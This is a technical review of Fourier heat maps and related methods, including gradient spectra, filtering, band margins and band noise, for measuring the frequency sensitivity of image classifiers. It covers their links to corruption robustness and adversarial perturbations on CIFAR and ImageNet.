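| *A Spectral Perspective*, CIFAR-10 | natural, adversarial | 5.6 | 18.0 |
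| *A Spectral Perspective*, CIFAR-100 | natural, adversarial | 25.1 | 45.8 |
| Vaish and colleagues, ImageNet | PRIME, PRIME with waves | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| *FastDINOv2*, 100 ImageNet classes | baseline, new schedule | 21.4 | 21.6 |

Suppose a broad pattern gives Yin and colleagues' naturally trained CIFAR-10 network an error rate of 10% and their adversarially trained one 17%. The adversarially trained network would look more sensitive on the map, even though the pattern would have raised its error by only 4.2 points above its clean error, compared with 6.3 points for the naturally trained network.

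This matters most at the centre of the map, where the patterns add the fewest errors and clean errors make up a larger share of the total. Part of the adversarially trained network's apparent loss at the lowest frequencies may therefore come from its lower clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is less of a concern for Gaussian augmentation, where the clean error rates differ by only 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet.

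At high frequencies, the raw maps instead understate the gain from adversarial training, because the adversarially trained network makes more errors on clean images but fewer on perturbed ones. The gains that Yin and colleagues and *A Spectral Perspective* report over most of the spectrum are therefore better supported than the small losses at the centre.

Subtracting each network's clean error from every cell of its map helps, but doesn't make the comparison between two networks fair. A network that mislabels 46% of clean images has fewer correct answers to lose, and those are probably on the easier images. It is better to draw both maps using only images that both networks classify correctly when clean, so that both start with zero errors on the same images.

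### Reducing a map to one number

Averaging a map makes networks easier to rank, but it can hide changes in sensitivity at individual frequencies. Ueno and colleagues studied ResNet-18 networks with 90% of the weights pruned. They averaged their degradation rate (the relative rise in error after pruning) over low frequencies, high frequencies and the whole map.

The method builds on sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Pruning leaves fewer weights to perturb, so the method enlarges the perturbation as pruning proceeds, by a factor of about 3.2 when 90% of the weights have been removed. It also uses a new rule for choosing which weights to remove. The maps don't separate the effect of the larger perturbation from that of the new rule.

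The table shows their averages, in percent. The clean-image column applies the same formula to their published clean error rates, using 3.9% as the unpruned network's error rate.

| Pruning method | Clean images | Low frequencies | High frequencies | Whole map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | 64 | 9.45 | 3.80 | 5.02 |
| Hessian-Aware Pruning | 9 | 10.45 | 3.52 | 5.01 |
| AdaSAP | 168 | 12.46 | 15.29 | 14.68 |
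| Ueno and colleagues' method | 0 | 1.94 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

Optimal Brain Damage and Hessian-Aware Pruning performed almost equally well over the whole map, but Optimal Brain Damage did better at low frequencies and Hessian-Aware Pruning did better at high ones.

The two methods' low-frequency figures may also have different causes. Optimal Brain Damage raised the clean error from 3.9% to 6.4%, so even a pattern that caused no further errors would have a degradation rate of 64%. If 15% of the low-frequency cells were like this and the rest showed no degradation, the average would be 9.6%, almost exactly the published figure. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain the figure for Hessian-Aware Pruning, because its clean degradation is only about 9%. Some low-frequency patterns must have raised its error by a larger proportion.

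A severe but narrow weakness can also have little effect on a whole-map average. The lowest-frequency square in Yin and colleagues' noise test covers nine of the 1,024 cells in a CIFAR-10 map. If the error rate rose by 50 points in all nine, the average would rise by only 0.44 points. The average would fall overall if the error rate also fell by half a point in every other cell.

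## Whether the maps predict errors on corruptions and adversarial attacks

Photographs rarely have a single sinusoid added to them, so a Fourier heat map is most useful if it also predicts errors on more realistic perturbations. The maps predict the effects of some common corruptions fairly well, including noise and most kinds of blur, but they predict the effects of fog and contrast poorly. A high error rate in any cell reveals a weakness to adversarial attacks, but a classifier can still have such a weakness when error rates are low across the whole map.

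### Giving each corruption a spectrum

CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions, each at five levels of severity. To find a corruption's spectrum, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version, took the Fourier transform of the difference and averaged the magnitudes over the validation images. The differences for noise and many blurs are relatively strong at high frequencies, and those for fog and contrast are strongest at low frequencies.

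They then reduced each corruption to one number, the fraction of the difference's squared norm that lies at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

The high-pass filter H keeps a 27 × 27 square of entries around the highest frequency, or 71% of the grid, so noise with equal strength at every frequency has a fraction of about 0.71. As defined, the filter removes every pattern with two or fewer cycles along either axis, so even the finest vertical bars count as low-frequency. The fraction also does not measure how strong the corruption is.

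Yin and colleagues compared five networks with a naturally trained one. Three were trained with Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and AutoAugment, respectively. The other two had a fixed filter in front of the network, one that let through only low frequencies and one that removed the lowest. For each network, they plotted the change in accuracy on each corruption against that corruption's high-frequency fraction and fitted a line.

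Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter tended to raise accuracy on high-frequency corruptions and lower it on low-frequency ones. The high-pass filter reduced accuracy most on high-frequency corruptions. These trends match what one would expect from the heat maps of the noise-augmented and adversarially trained networks.

### Accuracy on individual corruptions

The table gives the accuracies that Yin and colleagues measured for a selection of the corruptions, in percent and averaged over the five severities.

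| Images | Natural | Gaussian | Adversarial | Low-pass | High-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 94 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 54 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 60 | 36 | 86 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 47 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 72 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 62 | 71 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 90 | 93 | 96 |
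| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 88 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 78 | 95 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 68 | 86 |

Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 72% and on contrast from 82% to 57%. Mean accuracy rose by almost six points, yet mean corruption error barely improved, from 100 to 98. Mean corruption error divides the network's error on each corruption by the naturally trained network's error and averages the ratios. The error on fog rose from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8, which offsets several large gains on noise.

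AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation and reduced the mean corruption error to 64. Its gains on both noise and fog show that a network can improve at one end of the frequency spectrum without getting worse at the other. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations, but AutoAugment's standard set also includes histogram equalisation, which changes contrast. The 95% accuracy on the contrast corruption may therefore be partly due to training on similar images.

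The results on ImageNet-C show the same trade-off. Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on shot noise from 43% to 68% and lowered it on fog from 57% to 47%. A high-pass filter that removed only patterns that do not vary along one of the axes raised accuracy on fog to 65% and on contrast from 44% to 49%. On CIFAR-10-C, the equivalent filter lowered accuracy on both fog and contrast.

### Why contrast and brightness behave differently

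A network can lose very different amounts of accuracy on corruptions with similarly low-frequency spectra. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, gave each CIFAR-10-C corruption a score that rises as its spectrum shifts towards low frequencies. Fog scored 12.85, contrast 12.14 and brightness 12.01. In Yin and colleagues' tests, however, Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast, but by only 2.5 on brightness, about as much as on clean images. This may be partly because the brightness changes are mild, since the naturally trained network was also almost as accurate on them as on clean images.

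Contrast differs from an added sinusoid in a more basic way. The benchmark lowers contrast by moving each pixel towards the image's mean m:

$$C(X) = m + a(X-m), \qquad C(X)-X = -(1-a)(X-m)$$

with a between 0 and 1. The difference is a faint negative of the photograph, so its spectrum has the same shape as the photograph's own. Contrast counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs are strongest at low frequencies. Relative to what was there before, it weakens every wave by the same factor, fine or broad.

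For a linear classifier with no constant term and weights that sum to zero, lowering contrast multiplies the score by a positive factor a. The score keeps its sign, so no label changes, whatever the classifier's heat map looks like. Gaussian augmentation may reduce accuracy on low-contrast images for a reason unrelated to frequency. A network trained on noisy images may learn to ignore faint patterns, and lowering contrast makes every pattern fainter.

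The results of adversarial training on contrast fit the frequency account less well. Adversarial training lowered mean accuracy by 5 points on contrast, compared with 9 points on clean images. The loss may be larger than this average at high severity, because Yin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 86% to 55%.

### The fog-noise experiment

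If a corruption's spectrum explains its effect, training on noise with the spectrum of fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with their fog noise:

$$\sum_{i,j} g_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad g_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Each g is a random strength, with a standard deviation matched to the benchmark's fog at that frequency. Training on this noise improved the centre of the network's heat map, but accuracy on the benchmark's fog fell at every severity:

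| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training, accuracy in % | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog-noise training, accuracy in % | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |
| Loss in points | 5.2 | 7.6 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 28.0 |

Lower accuracy on clean images might account for much of the loss at severity 1, but not for its growth to 28 points.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad structure, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies. In their filtering tests, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

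This can explain why robustness at low frequencies is hard to learn. It doesn't fully explain the result, because the network learned to tolerate broad sinusoids and still got worse on fog.

Another explanation is that fog isn't additive noise. The benchmark's fog adds a smooth, cloud-like pattern that brightens the image, then scales the result down, which lowers the photograph's contrast. Fog noise matches the average strength of each frequency but draws the waves independently, so they don't line up into clouds. It also leaves the photograph at full contrast. If training on noise makes a network ignore faint patterns, the network would make more errors on the benchmark's fog. That would also explain why Gaussian augmentation lowers accuracy on both fog and contrast. Testing the fog-noise network separately on the clouds and on the loss of contrast would show which causes the errors.

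Training on other corruptions also improves accuracy on fog unusually little. Yin and colleagues left out one corruption at a time and trained networks on all the others they could apply during training. Accuracy on the left-out corruption rose from 68% to 93% for shot noise and from 82% to 90% for contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% for fog.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, dispute a claim they attribute to Yin and colleagues, that training on low-frequency perturbations doesn't make networks robust at those frequencies. They trained networks on adversarial perturbations limited to one frequency at a time and found good robustness to attacks at the same frequency, including low ones. But Yin and colleagues' fog-noise network also became more robust to low-frequency sinusoids, so the two studies agree on that point. The network's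 added robustness to sinusoids didn't carry over to fog.

### Flattening the map with sinusoids

In a broader attempt to improve corruption robustness through the heat map, Soklaski and colleagues added sinusoids of all frequencies to the transformations that AugMix applies to training images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the mean error under sinusoids of norm 2 from 28% to 9%. The mean error on CIFAR-10-C fell much less, from 10.9% to 9.9%.

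The benefit was larger with weaker augmentation. Without AugMix, sinusoids lowered the CIFAR-10-C error from 27.0% to 18.1%. With a version of AugMix that only rotates, shears and shifts images, sinusoids lowered the error from 15.2% to 11.6%. AugMix already provides much of the robustness that sinusoids can add.

As a control, Soklaski and colleagues added brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness operations to AugMix instead of sinusoids, although these operations overlap with the benchmark's corruptions. The CIFAR-10-C error stayed at 10.9%, so the gain from sinusoids on that benchmark wasn't just due to having more kinds of transformation. On CIFAR-100-C, the control lowered the error from 36.3% to 35.5% and the sinusoids lowered it to 34.8%, so variety may explain about half of that gain.

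Adding the sinusoids to AugMix also reduced accuracy on severe contrast changes and impulse noise. The loss on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, is hard to explain from the map. A change to one pixel contains all frequencies equally, so a network that tolerates every sinusoid better might be expected to tolerate impulse noise better too. But a map of single frequencies can't capture the difference between a sinusoid, which spreads its change over the whole image, and impulse noise, which concentrates it in a few pixels.

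Soklaski and colleagues end by asking whether robustness to sinusoids in one range of frequencies and orientations reliably indicates robustness to corruptions made up mostly of those sinusoids. They also leave open whether their network would withstand other universal perturbations.

Vaish and colleagues later found that adding Fourier waves during training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 36.9% to 41.4% with TrivialAugment and from 43.6% to 47.2% with PRIME, and improved the heat maps as well. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain was 14.6 points with standard augmentation but only 0.8 with PRIME. These results are encouraging, but training on waves could improve the map and the corruption accuracy in separate ways, so the joint gains don't prove that one predicts the other.

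### Comparisons across many networks

Chan and colleagues changed a network's frequency preference more directly, by adding a term to the training loss that shifts the spectrum of the loss gradient towards low or high frequencies. A shift towards low frequencies reduced a standard network's mean corruption error from 100 to 95.8 and left clean accuracy unchanged at 93.1%. The network improved on 14 of 19 corruptions but lost 1.7 points on contrast. It gained 0.4 points on fog, contrary to the expected trade-off, but this gain is within the reported uncertainty.

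They also shifted an adversarially trained network towards high frequencies. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.2% on fog and from 44.1% to 50.9% on contrast. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so a general gain in accuracy can't explain the improvement. The uncertainties are about 3 to 4 points, so the result is stronger for contrast than for fog.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested a wider sample of 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. They filtered the test images to keep only low or only high frequencies, then divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the unfiltered ones. They averaged these ratios over several filter widths to get a low-frequency and a high-frequency bias for each network, and compared these biases with accuracy on several benchmarks.

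Across all 48 networks, low-frequency bias did not correlate meaningfully with robustness to corruptions. High-frequency bias correlated positively, but the gains levelled off or reversed once a network could use a little high-frequency information. Trends also differed between adversarially trained networks and the rest, among which low-frequency bias correlated moderately with corruption robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the biases they tested explains generalisation on its own.

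Their study is only indirect evidence about heat maps, because it tests networks on filtered images rather than images with added patterns. Their robustness score also averages many corruptions, so a gain on noise can cancel a loss on fog. A direct test would weight each network's heat map by the spectrum of each corruption and check whether the result predicts the error on that corruption better than clean accuracy does. None of these studies reports such a test.

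### Spectra of adversarial perturbations

Adversarial attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the norm of the total change within a chosen limit. The spectrum of the resulting perturbation shows which frequencies the attack uses most.

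Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of successful PGD perturbations. In the text, they describe the perturbations for the naturally trained network as more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images, but in the figure caption they describe them as uniformly distributed across frequencies. Both descriptions can be true, because a flat spectrum has a much larger share of high frequencies than a photograph does. The introduction's phrase "more high-frequency in nature" could wrongly suggest a peak at high frequencies. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

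These spectra broadly agree with the heat maps, in which the naturally trained network failed at almost all frequencies and the adversarially trained one was less robust to low frequencies than to high ones. Tsuzuku and Sato similarly found that, on the small datasets, FGSM perturbations were strongest near the sensitive spots in the networks' maps. The spectra varied with dataset and architecture, and not all peaked at high frequencies.

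For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato examined universal perturbations that earlier researchers had computed for six networks. The perturbations were strong at low and middle frequencies, where Tsuzuku and Sato's own maps showed the most damage. However, they compared the perturbations and maps by eye, and only VGG16 and GoogLeNet had both.

Taking the sign of the gradient also changes its spectrum. It turns a cosine into hard-edged stripes, with about 81% of their squared norm at the original frequency and the rest at higher multiples of it. An FGSM perturbation can therefore contain high frequencies that were not in the gradient.

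Maiya and colleagues restricted PGD to one frequency at a time, which gives a map of optimised attacks instead of fixed patterns. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against a naturally trained network and low-frequency attacks worked best against an adversarially trained one. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without reversing the trend across frequencies. Gradients on those datasets were concentrated at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training.

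*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports more uniform results. For four architectures on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, clean and adversarial images differed most in the upper part of the low-frequency band. The paper compares the images band by band using wavelets, which separate an image into frequency bands while keeping track of position. This measure depends on the image's own content in each band as well as on the perturbation, so it may differ from the spectrum of the perturbation alone.

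### Why a low-error map doesn't rule out attacks

A heat map tests one fixed pattern per cell, with a random sign. An attacker can choose the sign, phase and colours separately for each image and can combine all the frequencies. Apart from sampling noise, the cell's error rate is therefore a lower bound, but not an upper bound, on the error that an attack of the same norm could cause.

A linear classifier shows how large the gap can be. Suppose its weight image has norm 10, spread equally over all 1,024 frequencies of a 32 × 32 grid, and every test image has a margin of 1. Each frequency then has |W| = 10/32, and a sinusoid of norm 1 shifts the score by at most

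$$\sqrt2\cdot\frac{10}{32} = 0.44$$

This is less than the margin, so no label changes and the map of fooling ratios is blank. A perturbation in the direction of the weights shifts the score by 10 times its norm, so a norm of 0.11 is enough to change every label. The attack succeeds with about a ninth of the norm used for the blank map because it combines small effects from all the frequencies.

Attacks on real networks are also smaller than the patterns in many maps. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps has an l2 norm of at most 1.0 per channel, a quarter of the norm that Yin and colleagues used.

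### Why removing high frequencies is not a defence

The belief that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies has led researchers to propose blurring or JPEG compression as defences, since both remove fine detail. Yin and colleagues point out that their naturally trained network also made many errors at lower frequencies. An attacker who knows about the filter can search there instead. If L is a linear low-pass filter and the perturbation δ contains only frequencies that it leaves unchanged, then

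$$L(X+\delta) = L(X) + \delta$$

and the whole perturbation reaches the network.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that the best ImageNet defences it tested were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. Their apparent robustness depended on attackers using high frequencies. The leading CIFAR-10 defence, which used adversarial training, didn't share this weakness. The paper attributes this to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which leaves too little variety in frequency.

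Even without an attacker, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests by 4 points on clean images, 8 on the fog corruption and 13 on the contrast corruption.

Ignoring high frequencies may still help make a network robust. Among the 48 networks Gavrikov and Keuper tested, only those with almost no high-frequency bias reached the highest accuracy under PGD attacks. However, all of these top performers were adversarially trained, and some networks with equally little high-frequency bias did much worse.

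## Other ways to measure per-frequency sensitivity

Researchers have used at least four methods besides the Fourier heat map to measure how classifiers respond to spatial frequency. The results don't always match the heat maps, often because the methods measure different things.

| Measurement | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier heat map | adds one sinusoid of a fixed norm | How often does this pattern cause an error? |
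| Gradient spectrum | differentiates the loss with respect to each frequency | Which frequencies matter most for tiny changes? |
| Filtering | removes frequencies from the image | How much does the classifier need the image's own content there? |
| Margin in a band | searches the band for the smallest change that alters the label | How near is the decision boundary? |
| Band noise | raises the noise in a band until accuracy falls to 50% | How much noise can the classifier tolerate there? |

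### The gradient spectrum

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image gives how fast the loss changes with the value of each pixel in each colour channel. Krishnamachari and colleagues take the Fourier transform of this gradient to find how fast the loss changes with each frequency component of the image.

To see why this works, write the image as $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}x_f$, where $x_f$ is its list of Fourier coefficients and $\mathcal{F}$ is the unitary Fourier transform. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $x_f$ is the adjoint (the conjugate transpose) of $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ applied to the pixel gradient. For a unitary transform, the adjoint equals the inverse, so

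$$\nabla_{x_f}L = (\mathcal{F}^{-1})^{*}\,\nabla_x L = \mathcal{F}\,\nabla_x L$$

One backward pass through the network therefore gives the sensitivity to every frequency for one image, whereas a full CIFAR-10 heat map needs 514 classifications per image.

If G(k) is the transformed gradient at frequency k, adding a small sinusoid of norm v and phase φ changes the loss by about

$$v\sqrt2\,|G(k)|\cos\big(\varphi-\arg G(k)\big)$$

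This is the formula for a linear classifier with G in place of the weight spectrum W. The magnitude |G(k)| describes the effect at the most damaging phase, so, unlike a heat map, the result doesn't depend on a choice of phase.

Krishnamachari and colleagues average the gradient over the three colour channels before transforming it. The average measures the response to a pattern that is the same in all three channels, so it misses sensitivity to colour stripes. They then square the magnitudes to get the power at each frequency, leave out the uniform tint, and add up the power in rings around the centre of the spectrum. The value for ring k is its share of the total:

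$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|G(u,v)|^2}$$

where r is the distance from the centre, rounded to a whole number. They average these shares over 1,000 validation images.

The power in each ring is a sum over its frequencies, so larger rings tend to have higher totals. On a 32 × 32 grid, the ring at distance 3 contains 16 frequencies and the ring at distance 12 contains 68. A gradient with equal power at every frequency would therefore have more than four times as much power in the outer ring.

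The gradient spectrum also describes only the effect of tiny changes to each clean image, while a heat map at norm 4 tests a large one. The spectrum is divided by its total power, which removes the overall level of sensitivity, so a network whose loss responds ten times as strongly at every frequency has the same spectrum.

Despite these differences, the two measures broadly agree for Krishnamachari and colleagues' naturally trained networks. The gradients were strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low frequencies on SVHN, in line with the error maps for the two datasets. The SVHN result is more convincing, because summing over rings favours high frequencies.

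### Training networks to have a chosen gradient spectrum

Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested the connection by changing the gradient spectrum directly. They added a term to the training loss, with a weight of 0.5, that penalises the share of gradient power outside a chosen band. For CIFAR-10, the low band goes up to about 5 cycles, the middle band from about 5 to about 11, and the high band covers everything above that. Another version of the penalty favours spreading the gradient power evenly over the rings.

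In the error maps for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the networks trained for the low band were most sensitive to low-frequency sinusoids, and those trained for the middle band were most sensitive to middle-frequency ones. The networks trained for an even spread were sensitive across the spectrum. Krishnamachari and colleagues don't show an error map for the high band.

This is stronger evidence than the agreement between naturally trained networks, because the experimenters chose the band. The maps at norm 4 show that the penalty changed the response to large perturbations, not only the loss in a tiny region around each image.

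However, the gradient spectrum doesn't predict a network's overall error rate. The table shows error rates in percent, converted from the accuracies that Krishnamachari and colleagues report. The values at norm 4 are averages over all frequencies.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, norm 4 | SVHN, clean | SVHN, norm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5.1 | 68.5 | 3.6 | 22.6 |
| Low band | 12.9 | 52.5 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
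| Middle band | 9.4 | 45.7 | 6.9 | 29.1 |
| Even spread | 12.1 | 51.3 | 3.6 | 28.9 |

Training for the middle band lowered the mean error by 23 points on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 6.5 points on SVHN. A measure that records only shares can't show such changes.

### Filtering, and why reliance differs from fragility

Filtering tests whether a classifier relies on the image's own content at a frequency. This differs from the fragility that a heat map tests, which is whether adding a pattern at that frequency causes errors.

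A linear classifier shows how the two are related. If X(k) is the image's unitary Fourier coefficient at frequency k, that frequency and its mirror together contribute

$$2\,|W(k)|\,|X(k)|\cos\big(\arg X(k)-\arg W(k)\big)$$

to the score. Removing them has the same effect as subtracting a sinusoid of norm $\sqrt2\,|X(k)|$ whose phase matches the image's own wave. Because photographs have little content at high frequencies, removing one of these frequencies is a much smaller change than adding a heat-map pattern. A classifier can therefore be fragile at a high frequency without relying on it much. At low frequencies, the image's own wave may be much stronger than the added pattern, so the reverse is possible.

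What a filtering experiment measures also depends on the training images. Yin and colleagues both trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered photographs, which shows how much usable information a band contains. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies left, even though the photographs looked like blobs of colour. It was about 50% with only high frequencies left, although those photographs were nearly invisible until rescaled for display. Random guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1%. Both ends of the spectrum are therefore informative, but these results don't show how much a network trained on ordinary photographs uses each.

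To test that, Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and filtered only the test images. Accuracy was 94.9% on clean images, 78.1% when the filter kept frequencies up to 11 cycles, 24.9% when it kept frequencies up to 7, and 18.6% when it kept frequencies up to 5. The last filter keeps less than a tenth of the Fourier coefficients.

The low frequencies still contained enough information to classify most of the images. A network trained on images filtered at 5 cycles reached 86.6% accuracy on ordinary test images, and the network regularised for the low band classified 78.3% of the filtered images correctly. The naturally trained network evidently depended on finer detail, but the drop to 18.6% may overstate this dependence because heavily blurred images are also unlike any it was trained on.

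Gaussian data augmentation illustrates the difference between relying on a frequency and being fragile to noise at that frequency. In Yin and colleagues' heat maps, it greatly reduced the errors caused by fine patterns on CIFAR-10. In Krishnamachari and colleagues' filtering test, a network trained with Gaussian noise scored 19.5% at the strongest setting, hardly better than the naturally trained one. The adversarially trained network, in contrast, kept 67.5% accuracy on the filtered images, down from 81.6% on clean ones. Learning to tolerate added fine patterns apparently didn't enable the Gaussian-trained network to classify images without their own fine detail. The two tests used different residual networks, so measuring both properties on one network would give stronger evidence.

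### Removing equal amounts of the spectrum

Removing bands of equal width takes away far more of the image at low frequencies than at high ones. To make the comparison fairer, Abello, Hirata and Wang divided the spectrum into rings with equal total Fourier magnitude (*Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2021). They used five rings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for a set of ImageNet animal photographs and the face dataset VGGFace2. They then removed one ring at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy VGG, ResNet and DenseNet lost.

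On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth rings from the centre mattered more than the lower ones, and on SVHN the second and third did. On the larger ImageNet and face images, lower frequencies tended to matter most. Within each dataset, the architectures lost different amounts of accuracy, but the losses followed much the same pattern across the rings. Making the networks deeper had little effect on this pattern.

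Removing rings of equal total magnitude can change the image by different amounts. A low-frequency ring has a few large coefficients, so its squared norm is larger than a high-frequency ring's, which has many small ones. Abello and colleagues therefore also divided each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels. This ratio was highest at middle to high frequencies on every dataset, including ImageNet. So removing low frequencies can reduce accuracy most in total, while removing finer detail reduces it more for a given amount of change. The ratio is closer than the total loss to what a heat map measures.

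Abello and colleagues found no clear-cut evidence for or against a general high-frequency bias, and conclude that the effect may come more from the data than from the network. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* argues more firmly that classifiers use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones, and attributes this partly to how strongly each frequency occurs in the dataset.

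### Distance to the decision boundary

A heat map fixes the size of the perturbation and counts errors. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. For a set S of allowed perturbations, such as those in one frequency band, they define the margin as

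$$\min_{\delta\in S}\|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)$$

For a linear classifier with score $s(x)$, the margin for perturbations at a single frequency $k$, with any phase, is $|s(x)|/(\sqrt2\,|W(k)|)$, where $W(k)$ is the Fourier coefficient of the weights at $k$. If the weights contain one wave four times as strongly as another, the weaker wave must have four times the norm to reach the decision boundary. This ratio is the same for every image, so margins don't saturate as error rates do.

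For neural networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate the margin with the DeepFool attack, restricted to the chosen band. The attack may miss the smallest perturbation, so the estimate can be too high but not too low. They let pixel values leave the legal range because they want to measure distance rather than make realistic images.

Their bands come from the discrete cosine transform, whose building blocks are products of a vertical and a horizontal cosine and look like plaid rather than stripes. The main results are for the diagonal of the spectrum, where vertical and horizontal frequencies are equal, so they don't cover patterns such as fine vertical bars.

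On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were more even across frequencies. The ImageNet result supports Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that networks tolerate the highest-frequency patterns relatively well.

The ImageNet pattern could come from the architecture or from the data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues distinguished between the two by swapping the low and high frequencies in every image and training new networks on the result. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies along with the original low-frequency content. The new curves weren't exact mirror images of the old ones, so the data explain the main direction of the effect but not necessarily all of it.

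Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 images filtered to remove patterns above 7.5 cycles along either axis. Its margins at high frequencies became large, and its accuracy on ordinary images was 89.67%. Fine-tuning an ordinary network on the filtered images for a few epochs had a similar effect on the margins. Without fine-tuning, the ordinary network classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. They explain this failure by treating the filtering as a perturbation that moves images across the network's decision boundaries at high frequencies. A drop in accuracy after filtering can therefore reflect both reliance on the removed content and sensitivity to the change itself.

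Adversarial training increased the margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, the perturbations used during training were almost entirely low-frequency, so training on high-frequency perturbations alone can't explain the network's tolerance of them.

The directions chosen for measuring sensitivity can hide differences between the features a network uses and those it ignores. In an experiment with artificial data, each example had 100 dimensions, and only one direction separated the two classes. The trained network's median margin was 2.5 in that direction and 102 in a three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it. In a random three-dimensional subspace, the median margin was 27.9, because a slight overlap with the useful direction hid much of the contrast. Heat maps, which use sinusoids as their directions, can hide differences in the same way if a network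 uses features that mix many frequencies. On real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw differences between frequency bands but none with random directions.

### Comparing networks with people

Researchers can use band noise to give people and networks the same test. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) adapted the method from research on hearing. They tested 14 people and 76 networks on 1,100 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as bird, car and chair.

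They first made the photographs grey and cut their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would not push pixel values outside the allowed range. They then added noise limited to one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (its upper frequency is twice its lower one). The band centres ran from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. A bell-shaped curve fitted to these thresholds gives the centre and width of the frequency range in which noise disrupts recognition.

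This range was 1.00 octave wide for people. Among the networks, it varied from 2.30 octaves for the transformer ViT-B to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise that people could ignore, at both lower and higher frequencies, therefore still impaired the networks. Networks with narrower ranges had a stronger tendency to classify objects by shape rather than texture, and width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in that tendency.

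Even the weakest noise was stronger, relative to the picture, than the main patterns in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet heat maps. Its standard deviation was 0.02 at one-fifth contrast, which is equivalent to 0.1 at full contrast. The heat-map patterns have a root-mean-square size of 0.07 on full-contrast photographs.

The results for adversarial training seem to conflict with the heat maps. Among ten versions of ResNet-50, stronger adversarial training widened the range of frequencies the network was sensitive to, while Yin and colleagues found that it reduced errors over most of the CIFAR-10 spectrum. The octave scale may explain part of this conflict, because three of the seven noise bands lie below about 10 cycles per image, a region that covers only 0.6% of a 224 × 224 heat map. If the range widened mainly towards low frequencies, the change would be hard to see on a heat map.

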